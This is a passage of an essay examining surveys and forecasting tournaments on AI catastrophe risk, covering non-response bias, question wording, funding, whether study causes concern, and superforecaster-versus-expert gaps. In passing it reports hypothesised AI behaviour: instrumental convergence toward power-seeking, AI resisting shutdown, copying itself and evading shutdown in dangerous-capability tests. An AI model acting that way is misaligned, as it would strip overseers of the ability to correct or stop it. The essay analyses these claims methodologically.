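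A small group of enthusiasts or objectors therefore can't explain the 5% median, but a mild tendency across the whole field could. People who expect AI to change the world may be slightly more willing to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey about its future than people who see it as a useful branch of statistics. Those who expect great change are also more likely to give a high chance to extreme outcomes, both good and bad. This would raise the survey's estimates even if nobody took part out of fear, and a vague invitation wouldn't prevent it.

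### Who stayed silent

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

Some of these groups also differ in opinion. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate has little effect on the overall results. Suppose 30% of women and 40% of men put the risk at 10% or more. If women are 10% of the field and 7% of respondents, the survey result would be 39.3% instead of the true 39.0%.

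Reaching researchers from Asia at the same rate as everyone else would have moved the results the other way, toward somewhat more concern. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than the others did, and their median estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment were higher.

Industry researchers matter more to the question of what builders think. The UCL survey gives some reason to expect that those who didn't answer are less worried, since respondents at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But AI Impacts found that the industry researchers who answered the 2023 survey also gave medians of at least 5%. A $50 reward may mean less to a well-paid engineer, or to a professor with thousands of citations and little time. People who don't respond for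 such reasons needn't hold unusual opinions.

All these comparisons are limited because they include only the opinions of people who answered. The survey can show what 100 industry researchers believe, but those who ignored it might disagree. Adjusting for region and employer wouldn't solve this, just as matching respondents to the population didn't correct the election survey discussed earlier.

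The best evidence that worried people didn't drive the result comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject, since they are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm. The survey asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "very little" (illustrated on the form with "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times), the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. However, people who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher chances of an extremely bad outcome.

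Even so, these people also chose to answer. Researchers who think the subject is silly have also given it little thought, and they might be the ones who didn't respond. By the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI's dangers, respondents could also have become somewhat worried from the news without thinking about the subject for long.

The organisers could check for non-response bias with a follow-up survey. They could choose a few hundred of the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the original, offer them several times the original payment, and ask only the question about extinction. If most replied and their median was also 5%, there would be little reason to worry about non-response. Comparing the small paid and unpaid groups from 2023 would be a rougher test, since payment should bring in people with less interest in the topic. But each group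 had only about 1,000 addresses, so there would be too few replies to detect a modest difference in opinion.

### The wording of the question

Survey results can depend on how the questions are worded as well as on who answers them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised one survey for how it framed its questions about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking for probabilities treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms.

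The complaint that the survey hides disagreement is weak, because Grace and colleagues report the very wide spread of answers as well as the medians. For example, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Anyone who quotes only the 5% median leaves this out, but that is a fault in the quoting.

The complaint about numbers is much stronger, because small changes in wording can change them a lot. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by given years, and asked others for the year by which the chance would reach given levels. The 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 with the second. The researchers split respondents at random, so selection can't explain the difference.

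Estimates of very small probabilities may be especially sensitive to how a question is presented. In research connected with the 2022 forecasting tournament, college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of other rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. Grace and colleagues concede that something similar might apply to AI researchers, though they expect people with mathematical training to be harder to sway.

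The median of 5% among people who had barely thought about the subject may partly reflect how people express small probabilities. AI Impacts itself warns that some respondents may say 5% when they mean something closer to 0.01%. People with no settled view may pick a small round number when asked for a percentage. If so, their agreement with respondents who had thought about the subject more is less reassuring than it looks, since some respondents may agree only on which number to write for a small chance. Organisers could test this by showing a random half of the respondents some examples of rare events before they answer.

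Critics also suspect that the questions put the idea of catastrophe in respondents' minds, or led sceptics to quit halfway through. AI Impacts answers that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. That and the low dropout rate make this version of the criticism unconvincing.

### Who pays for the questions

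Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the authors' survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the series. Scientific American also mentions effective altruism, whose critics say its interest in speculative disasters distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

Grace replies that she has little reason to please her funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of the money raised for the survey also goes to respondents, to reduce non-response bias. She says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then feel obliged to bias the results for the funders.

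That is a reasonable answer to a charge of cheating, and the team also preregistered its analysis plan and published the anonymised data. But funders can affect the evidence without anyone cheating, by paying for the questions that interest them. Donors who thought extinction from AI was a fantasy are unlikely to have paid thousands of researchers to estimate its probability. The published figures on AI risk therefore come mostly from questions that people worried about AI thought worth asking.

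The UCL team also had a point of view. In its paper, the team urges policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A question that allows only one greatest worry suits that view, because people will nearly always choose a danger they see every day over one that most of them consider serious but unlikely. Both teams wrote questions that were likely to make their own concerns look important.

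Of the two surveys, only the AI Impacts one, with all its problems, shows how likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is, because the UCL team never asked. AI Impacts also claims less for the numbers than many people who quote them. It regards them as rough guesses, valuable mainly because they disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. A moderate non-response bias doesn't undermine that conclusion.

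### How old the answers are

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published the results as of early December 2026. When AlexChalk asked an online forum for newer surveys in July 2025 (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. The latest published figures from the series are therefore from October 2023, long before AI could prove famous conjectures.

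Estimates from 2023 may be more out of date on some questions than on others. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents expected an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years and in 2016, when a somewhat higher share of the people invited responded.

That stability is some evidence against a large bias that varies from year to year, but it can't rule out one that stays the same. Not every survey has found 5%, either. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, in which 524 of 2,652 people took part and the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

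## Whether study causes concern or concern causes study

Safety researchers tend to give higher estimates of the risk than other AI researchers. Either studying the risk made them worried (a learning effect), or they studied it because they were already worried.

If studying AI risk made the specialists worried, it would probably worry an outsider too, so the outsider can save time by moving towards their estimates now. But if worry led them to study it, their estimates deserve little more weight than the opinions they held before they had read anything.

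### What each explanation predicts

Suppose safety researchers put the risk at 20% on average, and students who have never studied it put it at 3%. If selection explains the whole gap, the researchers would already have said 20% when they were students, whereas if learning explains it, they would have started at 3% like their classmates.

Surveying the same people before and after they study isn't enough to show whether study causes concern, because people whose concern fades are more likely to leave. If study made some students more worried and others less, and only the worried stayed, a survey that followed only those who stayed would record a rise from 3% to 20%, even though study had made the average student no more worried.

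| | Future safety researchers, before study | The same people, after study | People who studied, then did something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 20% | 20% | About 3% |
| Learning only | 3% | 20% | 20% |
| Study moves people both ways, and the worried stay | 3% | 20% | Below 3% |

The people in the last column are the most informative, and surveys of safety researchers leave them out.

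Even if studying AI risk does make people more concerned, that wouldn't prove the specialists right. A course that assigned only one side's arguments would change minds too, so what people read matters as well as whether it changed their views.

### Knowing the vocabulary

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, directly compared concern with knowledge. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 replies. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work.

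Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from safety research. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power or avoid being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) People who knew the idea less well were more likely to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Another idea was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

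Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But someone who finds the idea of an AI catastrophe silly has no reason to learn its vocabulary, so selection would also make sceptics less familiar with the research. A sceptic could also argue that people may worry because they don't understand how AI works, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning concepts.

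The link between knowledge and concern was also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, could have produced most of that correlation. Their agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's on a five-point scale. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 1.5 standard deviations higher, these differences alone would give a correlation of about −0.18, even if knowing the term made no difference to anybody else.

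Whether someone knows a term also doesn't show whether they have considered the idea. About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them barely knew the term.

Experience in AI research doesn't seem to increase concern. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which reexamined the 2022 AI Impacts data, found that researchers with five years of experience or less saw greater risks than more experienced researchers did. If working on AI increased concern, we would expect the opposite. But the younger researchers also trained when AI risk was a more respectable subject, and working on machine learning doesn't necessarily involve studying its dangers.

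### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, came closer to testing this by interviewing AI researchers who had mostly not sought the subject out. Gates spoke with 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, and picked 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading conferences. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

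Gates presented the researchers with two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down. The researchers were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid. Of the 58 with a recorded answer, 24 said they had changed their mind about something during the interview. Gates warns that this share is too high because of who was asked, but 24 is still a quarter of everyone interviewed.

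Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of them and 82 replied, a much higher response rate than any of the large surveys had. Just over half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those who had reported changing their minds at the time were much more likely to report a lasting effect.

If an hour's conversation can affect half of a mostly random group for months, selection probably doesn't explain all of the concern among people who study AI risk. But Gates didn't ask in the follow-up which way people's beliefs had moved, so a researcher who came away thinking the arguments were weaker than expected could also have answered yes. Gates also had no comparison group that spent the hour discussing something else, and some people may have said yes to be polite.

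Being affected by the arguments was also very different from joining the field. Thirteen of the 55 researchers with a recorded answer were potentially interested in alignment research, but none of the people who later did something new at work had expressed that interest in the interview. Researchers mostly wanted to know whether there was an alignment problem close to what they already worked on. Entry to the field may therefore depend on skills and current projects as well as belief, which would weaken selection by belief.

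Gates also found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments. We would expect this from entry by ability if more able people find the case for concern more convincing. However, Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some will have appeared by chance.

### Experiments with arguments

If experimenters randomly assign what people read, earlier worry can't explain a difference between the groups. Field's survey included such an experiment. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short passages, and rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

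Concern rose slightly after the reading, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and the reading was meant to take less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that one striking essay would convert a typical expert.

Members of the public don't change their risk estimates much either. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a small, informal poll of Americans, run in four versions. When people saw counterarguments with an argument for risk, they lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons affected both their first estimates and how much they changed them.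 The same argument can leave people more or less worried depending on what comes with it, so a learning effect measured on one reading list may not hold for another.

Views changed much more after the Harvard event, where the audience's median had started in the 40–60% band. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report a median of 70% afterwards among the 89 people who answered both times. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, and included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions.

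Sixty percent of the people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them, though that may have been only one or two people. Learning would explain this pattern, since the newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time and the experts weren't. But people answered straight after listening to a persuasive author, and there was no comparison group. We also don't know whether the newcomers were still as worried a month later.

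Organisers of safety courses could collect better data, because they can question people at the start and again at the end. They don't seem to have published much of it. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone involved in Alignment Jams, a series of short research events, offered to share surveys of participants' attitudes before and after two of them. The same team had asked 70 people which arguments about AI risk had converted them. Their answers could help an organiser choose a reading list but, like Bergal's career stories, they leave out people who weren't persuaded. In a survey connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, most of the 61 people asked about their next steps planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship.

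### Philosophers of religion

A reader who objected to the use of Bensinger's 2021 survey of AI safety researchers compared it to citing philosophers of religion as evidence that most philosophers believe in God. Philosophy of religion has much better data on whether studying a subject changes people's beliefs or their beliefs lead them to study it.

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, found that 78% of philosophers of religion accepted theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. No other subject in their 100-question survey showed nearly as large a gap between specialists and the rest. Bourget and Chalmers note that people's views can influence what they specialise in and that specialising can influence their views, but they can't distinguish the two effects with their data.

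De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen their field. She recruited them through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and analysed 139 replies. About 44% gave a religious upbringing or identity as a reason. Seventeen people had moved from belief to unbelief, and 13 from unbelief to belief.

Her figures allow a rough reconstruction for the 118 people who now clearly count as theists, atheists or agnostics:

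| | Theist now | Atheist or agnostic now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed before | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Didn't believe before | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total | 85 | 33 | 118 |

(The table assumes that anyone De Cruz didn't count as a convert had always held the same position, which simplifies some complicated histories.)

About a fifth of these people changed sides, but the changes almost cancelled out. Believers made up 73% of the group before and make up 72% now. The specialists were already far more religious than other philosophers, so on these figures selection explains nearly all of the gap.

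The table can also support the opposite conclusion. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, argues for comparing how likely each side is to convert. He calculates that 20% of the theists lost their belief while 39% of the non-theists became theists. He should have divided by each group's starting size instead of its current size, but the table gives a similar result when this is corrected, with 14% of believers leaving and 34% of non-believers converting. If ordinary philosophers, 17% of whom are theists, converted at those corrected rates, 43% would end up as theists, which would be a large learning effect.

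The rates probably don't apply to ordinary philosophers, though. Someone who becomes religious has a new reason to specialise in the philosophy of religion, while someone who loses their faith may lose interest in the subject. De Cruz's survey would include the first person and miss the second. She also asked about changes over a whole lifetime, so some of the conversions may have come before specialist study and prompted it. AI safety has the same problem, because a researcher who says the arguments changed her mind may be describing what happened before she joined the field.

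Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers that the same philosophers gave in 2009 and 2020, so they didn't have to rely on memory. On most questions the net change was under two percentage points, although people changing their minds in opposite directions could have cancelled each other out. On at least one question, philosophy departments became more favourable to a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience), while the individuals who answered both surveys became less favourable. The departments' average rose because other people had joined or answered.

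De Cruz doesn't think self-selection alone gives a philosopher reason to doubt her own conclusions. A Christian who learns that her upbringing drew her to the field would also need some reason to think it had made her unreliable. That standard is fair to the philosopher, who can recheck her arguments, but it doesn't help an outsider who is only counting how many experts hold each view.

There may also be reason to suspect unreliability. De Cruz cites experiments in which theists and atheists each gave higher ratings to arguments about God's existence that supported their own view. If safety researchers and sceptics read the same papers in this way, study could widen their disagreement, and what looked like learning would partly be an effect of their initial beliefs.

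The parallel has limits. Many people grow up with a religion and can lose their family's approval if they give it up. Those who work at faith-based institutions, as 30% of De Cruz's respondents did, might also lose their jobs. Few people grow up with a view on AI catastrophe, so a student's first opinion may be a guess that a month's reading easily replaces. Learning could therefore matter much more in AI safety than in the philosophy of religion. The evidence about AI also changes from month to month, whereas most arguments about God are centuries old.

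### The contrast with climate science

Selection may be just as strong in climate science, since many people presumably enter it because they care about the environment. It matters less there because people can check whether the planet has warmed without polling climate scientists. Readings from thermometers, satellites and tide gauges don't depend on what researchers believe. A researcher who joined the field hoping to show that warming was exaggerated would still have to explain those readings.

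Measurement doesn't remove every disagreement. De Cruz describes the philosopher Thomas Kelly's view that evidence narrows what a person can reasonably believe to a range of views. On climate change, the evidence rules out denying that humans are a cause but leaves room to disagree about how bad the effects will be. Selection can still shift the experts' average view within that range, so it is a bigger worry for forecasts of damage in 2100 than for the temperature record.

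The range of estimates is much wider for AI catastrophe. No instrument measures the chance that a future system will escape human control, so informed people defend estimates as different as 0.1% and 25%.

### Following students from the start

To separate the effects of study from those of selection, researchers would have to survey people before they choose a field and again later. PhilPeople, the website that publishes the philosophers' survey, offers comparisons of the same people over 11 years, but those people were already philosophers when the comparison began.

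A better study could recruit 10,000 first-year students in computer science, mathematics and philosophy and ask each to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, using one fixed definition. The survey would include a dozen questions on other subjects so that it didn't especially attract students already worried about AI. The researchers would repeat the questions every year for a decade and record what each student read and what work they went on to do.

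If 1% of the students became safety researchers, there would be 100 of them. With the spread of opinion used in the threshold model, their average opinion would have a margin of error of about 0.3 in log-odds, roughly enough to tell 3% from 4%. It would be just as important to keep paying the students who lost interest, because their answers would show whether studying the risk worries people who don't stay in the field.

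Suppose the future safety researchers started at 8% and ended at 20%, while their classmates went from 3% to 4%. In log-odds, the gap between the groups would have grown from 1.03 to 1.79, so 58% of the final gap would have existed before anyone studied. The other 42% could come from learning, or from worried people staying while others left. If students who read the same material and then took other jobs had also risen to about 20%, learning would be the better explanation.

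Such a study would take ten years, and its results may come too late to inform decisions about AI. A lottery could give a partial answer within a year. A programme like MATS, which turns away most of its finalists, could fill its last few places at random from applicants it rated equally, then survey the lottery's winners and losers a year later. Any difference would understate the effect of study, since some of the losers would study elsewhere. The result would also hold only for people interested enough to apply.

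To test how study affects people who didn't choose the subject themselves, researchers could pay randomly chosen students to take a term's course and assign the courses by lottery. One course would teach the best case that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, another would teach the best case that it isn't, and a third would cover an unrelated subject, to show how much the news had changed opinions. If both AI courses moved students towards similar estimates of the risk, the evidence itself probably persuaded them. If each course moved students towards its own conclusion, then when a safety researcher says that study changed her mind, the change may mainly reflect which side's case she studied.

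## Forecasters as outside judges

Superforecasters seem to offer a way around the problem. They earned the title by forecasting other subjects well. If they then studied AI risk, they might form a neutral pool, meaning a group of informed people who were not selected for how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. They also have little to lose by changing their minds, since a superforecaster whose estimate of the risk moves from 0.1% to 30%, or back, keeps the same reputation and usually the same job.

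### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters and the rest were specialists, typically from universities, research labs and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then argued in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group, and the members argued again before everyone submitted new individual forecasts.

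It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy about extinction by 2100, because the question can't be settled before then and nobody would be alive to collect if extinction occurred. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary forecasting contests work poorly for such questions because feedback is slow and near-term events that stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The tournament's organisers therefore also rewarded persuasive explanations and used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The hope is that people will have to examine the evidence carefully to predict what other careful people will conclude. People who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether that holds for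 forecasts that run for decades.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, and the median expert on existential risk in general put it at 4.75%. Converted to odds, the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and the existential risk experts' median was about 13 times the superforecasters'.

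Four months of discussion hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the deadlock would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't risk an embarrassing result. They also found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave unusually extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried other people would be.

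Part of the deadlock has a more charitable explanation. As the threshold model showed, evidence whose strength everyone agrees on doesn't change the ratio between two groups' odds, so the groups could have learned a lot from four months of reading and still had odds that differed by a factor of eight. But the participants also had different knowledge to share, which should have brought them somewhat closer.

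### Which experts took part

The gap may partly reflect how the organisers recruited their experts. They advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, among other places, and the application form asked for views on existential risk. According to the tournament's report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

That is a big difference, but it probably can't explain the whole gap. Take the AI experts' median of 3% and the spread of opinion used in the threshold model, and suppose that the 42% who had been to meetups were exactly the 42% who were most worried. Removing them all would leave a median of 1.3%, still more than three times the superforecasters' figure. (The 42% covers experts in every subject, so the share among AI experts could have been higher.)

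Attending a meetup is only one sign of selection. All the experts had volunteered to spend months on a tournament about existential risk, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Their departure raised the median if those who quit were mainly people who found the exercise silly, but it may have made no difference if they were just busy. The medians for AI experts and general experts also come from small samples, a few dozen people at most, because the 89 specialists were spread across several subjects.

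### Eight weeks of argument

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. In spring 2023 the institute's follow-up panel of sceptics and concerned participants, described earlier, gave people a much better chance to do so.

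The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the gap between their median estimates narrowed by only about 8% in log-odds, with the sceptics ending at 0.12% and the concerned participants at 20%. Some of that movement had nothing to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

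Neither ignorance of the arguments nor doubt that powerful AI is coming explains much of the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that decides what happens in the world, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

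The two groups disagree much less over a longer period. The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human wellbeing. The median estimate was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", which suggests that they took the subject seriously.

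The main question counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and this narrow definition may also hide some agreement or disagreement. One outside commenter who worried about AI taking over thought it covered about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI, since AI might seize control without wrecking the economy or killing nearly everyone.

### What would change their minds

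The researchers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't.

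Yet the researchers expected the answer to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. An example from the report helps explain why even a good crux closes so little of the gap. A concerned participant starts with an estimate of 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, has to be 25%, because otherwise she should have changed her estimate already. She thinks the event that would change her estimate dramatically is unlikely, and the more likely outcome raises it by less than 5 points.

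The two groups approached the particular questions from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents.

Both groups also said it would be very informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted people would be a sign of surprising new information. That is a sensible reason to take notice, but this reliance on peers means the 11 people on each side are not independent sources of evidence. By Goldman's reasoning, an outsider should give their agreement less weight than the same agreement among people who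 had never discussed their views with each other.

### The expert panel

The tournament and its follow-up took place before most of the recent progress in AI. Since June 2025, the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is due to continue until 2028. It surveys the same people repeatedly, so changes in the results are less likely to come from changes in who answered.

The institute recruits experts mainly for their standing in their fields. When the panel began, it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy. Forty-one of the computer scientists were professors, mostly at top-20 institutions. The policy group came from organisations with quite different outlooks, such as the Brookings Institution and AI Now. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Recruiting by prominence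 is less likely to favour people worried about AI than advertising on the Effective Altruism Forum, but a busy professor who thinks forecasts about AI are worthless probably won't agree to make them every month.

The panel's early results didn't show that builders expect faster progress than economists do, as they should if they chose their work out of optimism about the speed of progress. The institute made 408 comparisons between the forecasts of the four kinds of expert and found 32 statistically significant differences, when about 20 would be expected by chance. But only 20 of the industry members worked at the leading AI companies, where such optimism is probably strongest. Most of the disagreement was between individuals within each profession. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the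 other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040 made in summer 2025 with those made in April and May 2026. The scale puts electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10, the maximum. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them halved. The public's average barely changed.

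On some questions the superforecasters now go further than the experts:

| Spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year by which AI is as likely as not to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share who expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

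A forecaster can give high answers to both the first and last of these questions without contradiction, because an event that kills 50 people, though terrible, could happen in a country that AI was making much richer. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

### Whether the old gap persists

In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert put the chance of a far larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, as quoted at the start. In the rapid case, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on that scale to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters are still much less worried.

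Superforecasters' agreement with experts on other questions is weak evidence about how they judge extinction risk. In 2022 the two groups often agreed about the next few years, but their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. In 2023 the sceptical and concerned participants agreed almost exactly about whether powerful AI would arrive this century, but their estimates of the chance that it would end civilisation differed more than a hundredfold. A superforecaster could now expect AGI by 2047, as the median one does, and still put the chance of extinction well below 1%.

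The experts' answers suggest that some of the old gap depended on which experts the institute had asked. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the 2022 tournament asked about catastrophe as well as extinction, with the same threshold of a tenth of the population dying within five years. The median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the panel's experts gave 5% in 2026 when the question didn't specify how fast AI would progress. AI had advanced remarkably in the meantime, which would more likely have made experts more worried. The lower figure is therefore probably due to the panel's makeup, which includes economists and policy experts as well as AI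 specialists, rather than to experts becoming less worried.

### Did the worried forecasters leave?

Superforecasters may be less neutral than they seem, because those who came to fear AI may have left forecasting to work on AI safety. The people still available for a tournament would then be those who had looked at the problem and not become worried, or had never looked at it.

Worried superforecasters surely do leave sometimes, but implausibly many would have had to leave to produce the 2022 gap. Suppose superforecasters had started with a median of 3%, like the AI experts, and with the spread of opinion in the threshold model. The most worried 84% would have had to leave for departures alone to lower the median to 0.38%. If opinion were twice as spread out, about half would still have had to leave.

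Some forecasters who are worried about AI also stay in forecasting. Samotsvety, the group whose members compared arguments for AI risk to Christian apologetics, has an excellent record and gave much higher estimates in 2022 than the tournament's superforecasters did. Good forecasters can therefore disagree widely about AI, so someone who wanted a higher or lower estimate could get one by choosing which good forecasters to ask.

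### Does short-range skill carry over?

A more serious doubt is whether skill at predicting next year's events helps with a catastrophe that has never happened. The tournament's 38 resolved questions offer a partial test. The two groups' overall accuracy was about equal, but superforecasters were especially likely to underestimate AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk, so accuracy here gives no reason to trust the low estimates over the high ones, or the reverse.

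The well-known claim that superforecasters beat experts is also less well supported than it sounds. One critic points out that the researchers used a purpose-built algorithm to combine the superforecasters' answers, while the experts traded on a prediction market with little money in it. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

Almost everyone's forecasts of AI since then have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd is on the panel himself and had expected faster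 progress than most of its members, so he may have welcomed this result, but he reports that his own forecasts were mostly too slow as well.

This should lower confidence in the superforecasters' figures for catastrophe less than it might seem, at least if their only mistake was about when powerful AI arrives. The sceptics in 2023 already gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would take their estimate of catastrophe from 0.12% to 0.13%. Rapid progress also leaves less time to prepare, which is why the panel's experts put the risk five times as high in the rapid case as in the slow one. But a fivefold increase would still raise the sceptics' estimate only to 0.6%. For the figure to be anywhere near 20%, they would have to be wrong about what powerful AI does after it arrives, which no benchmark has tested.

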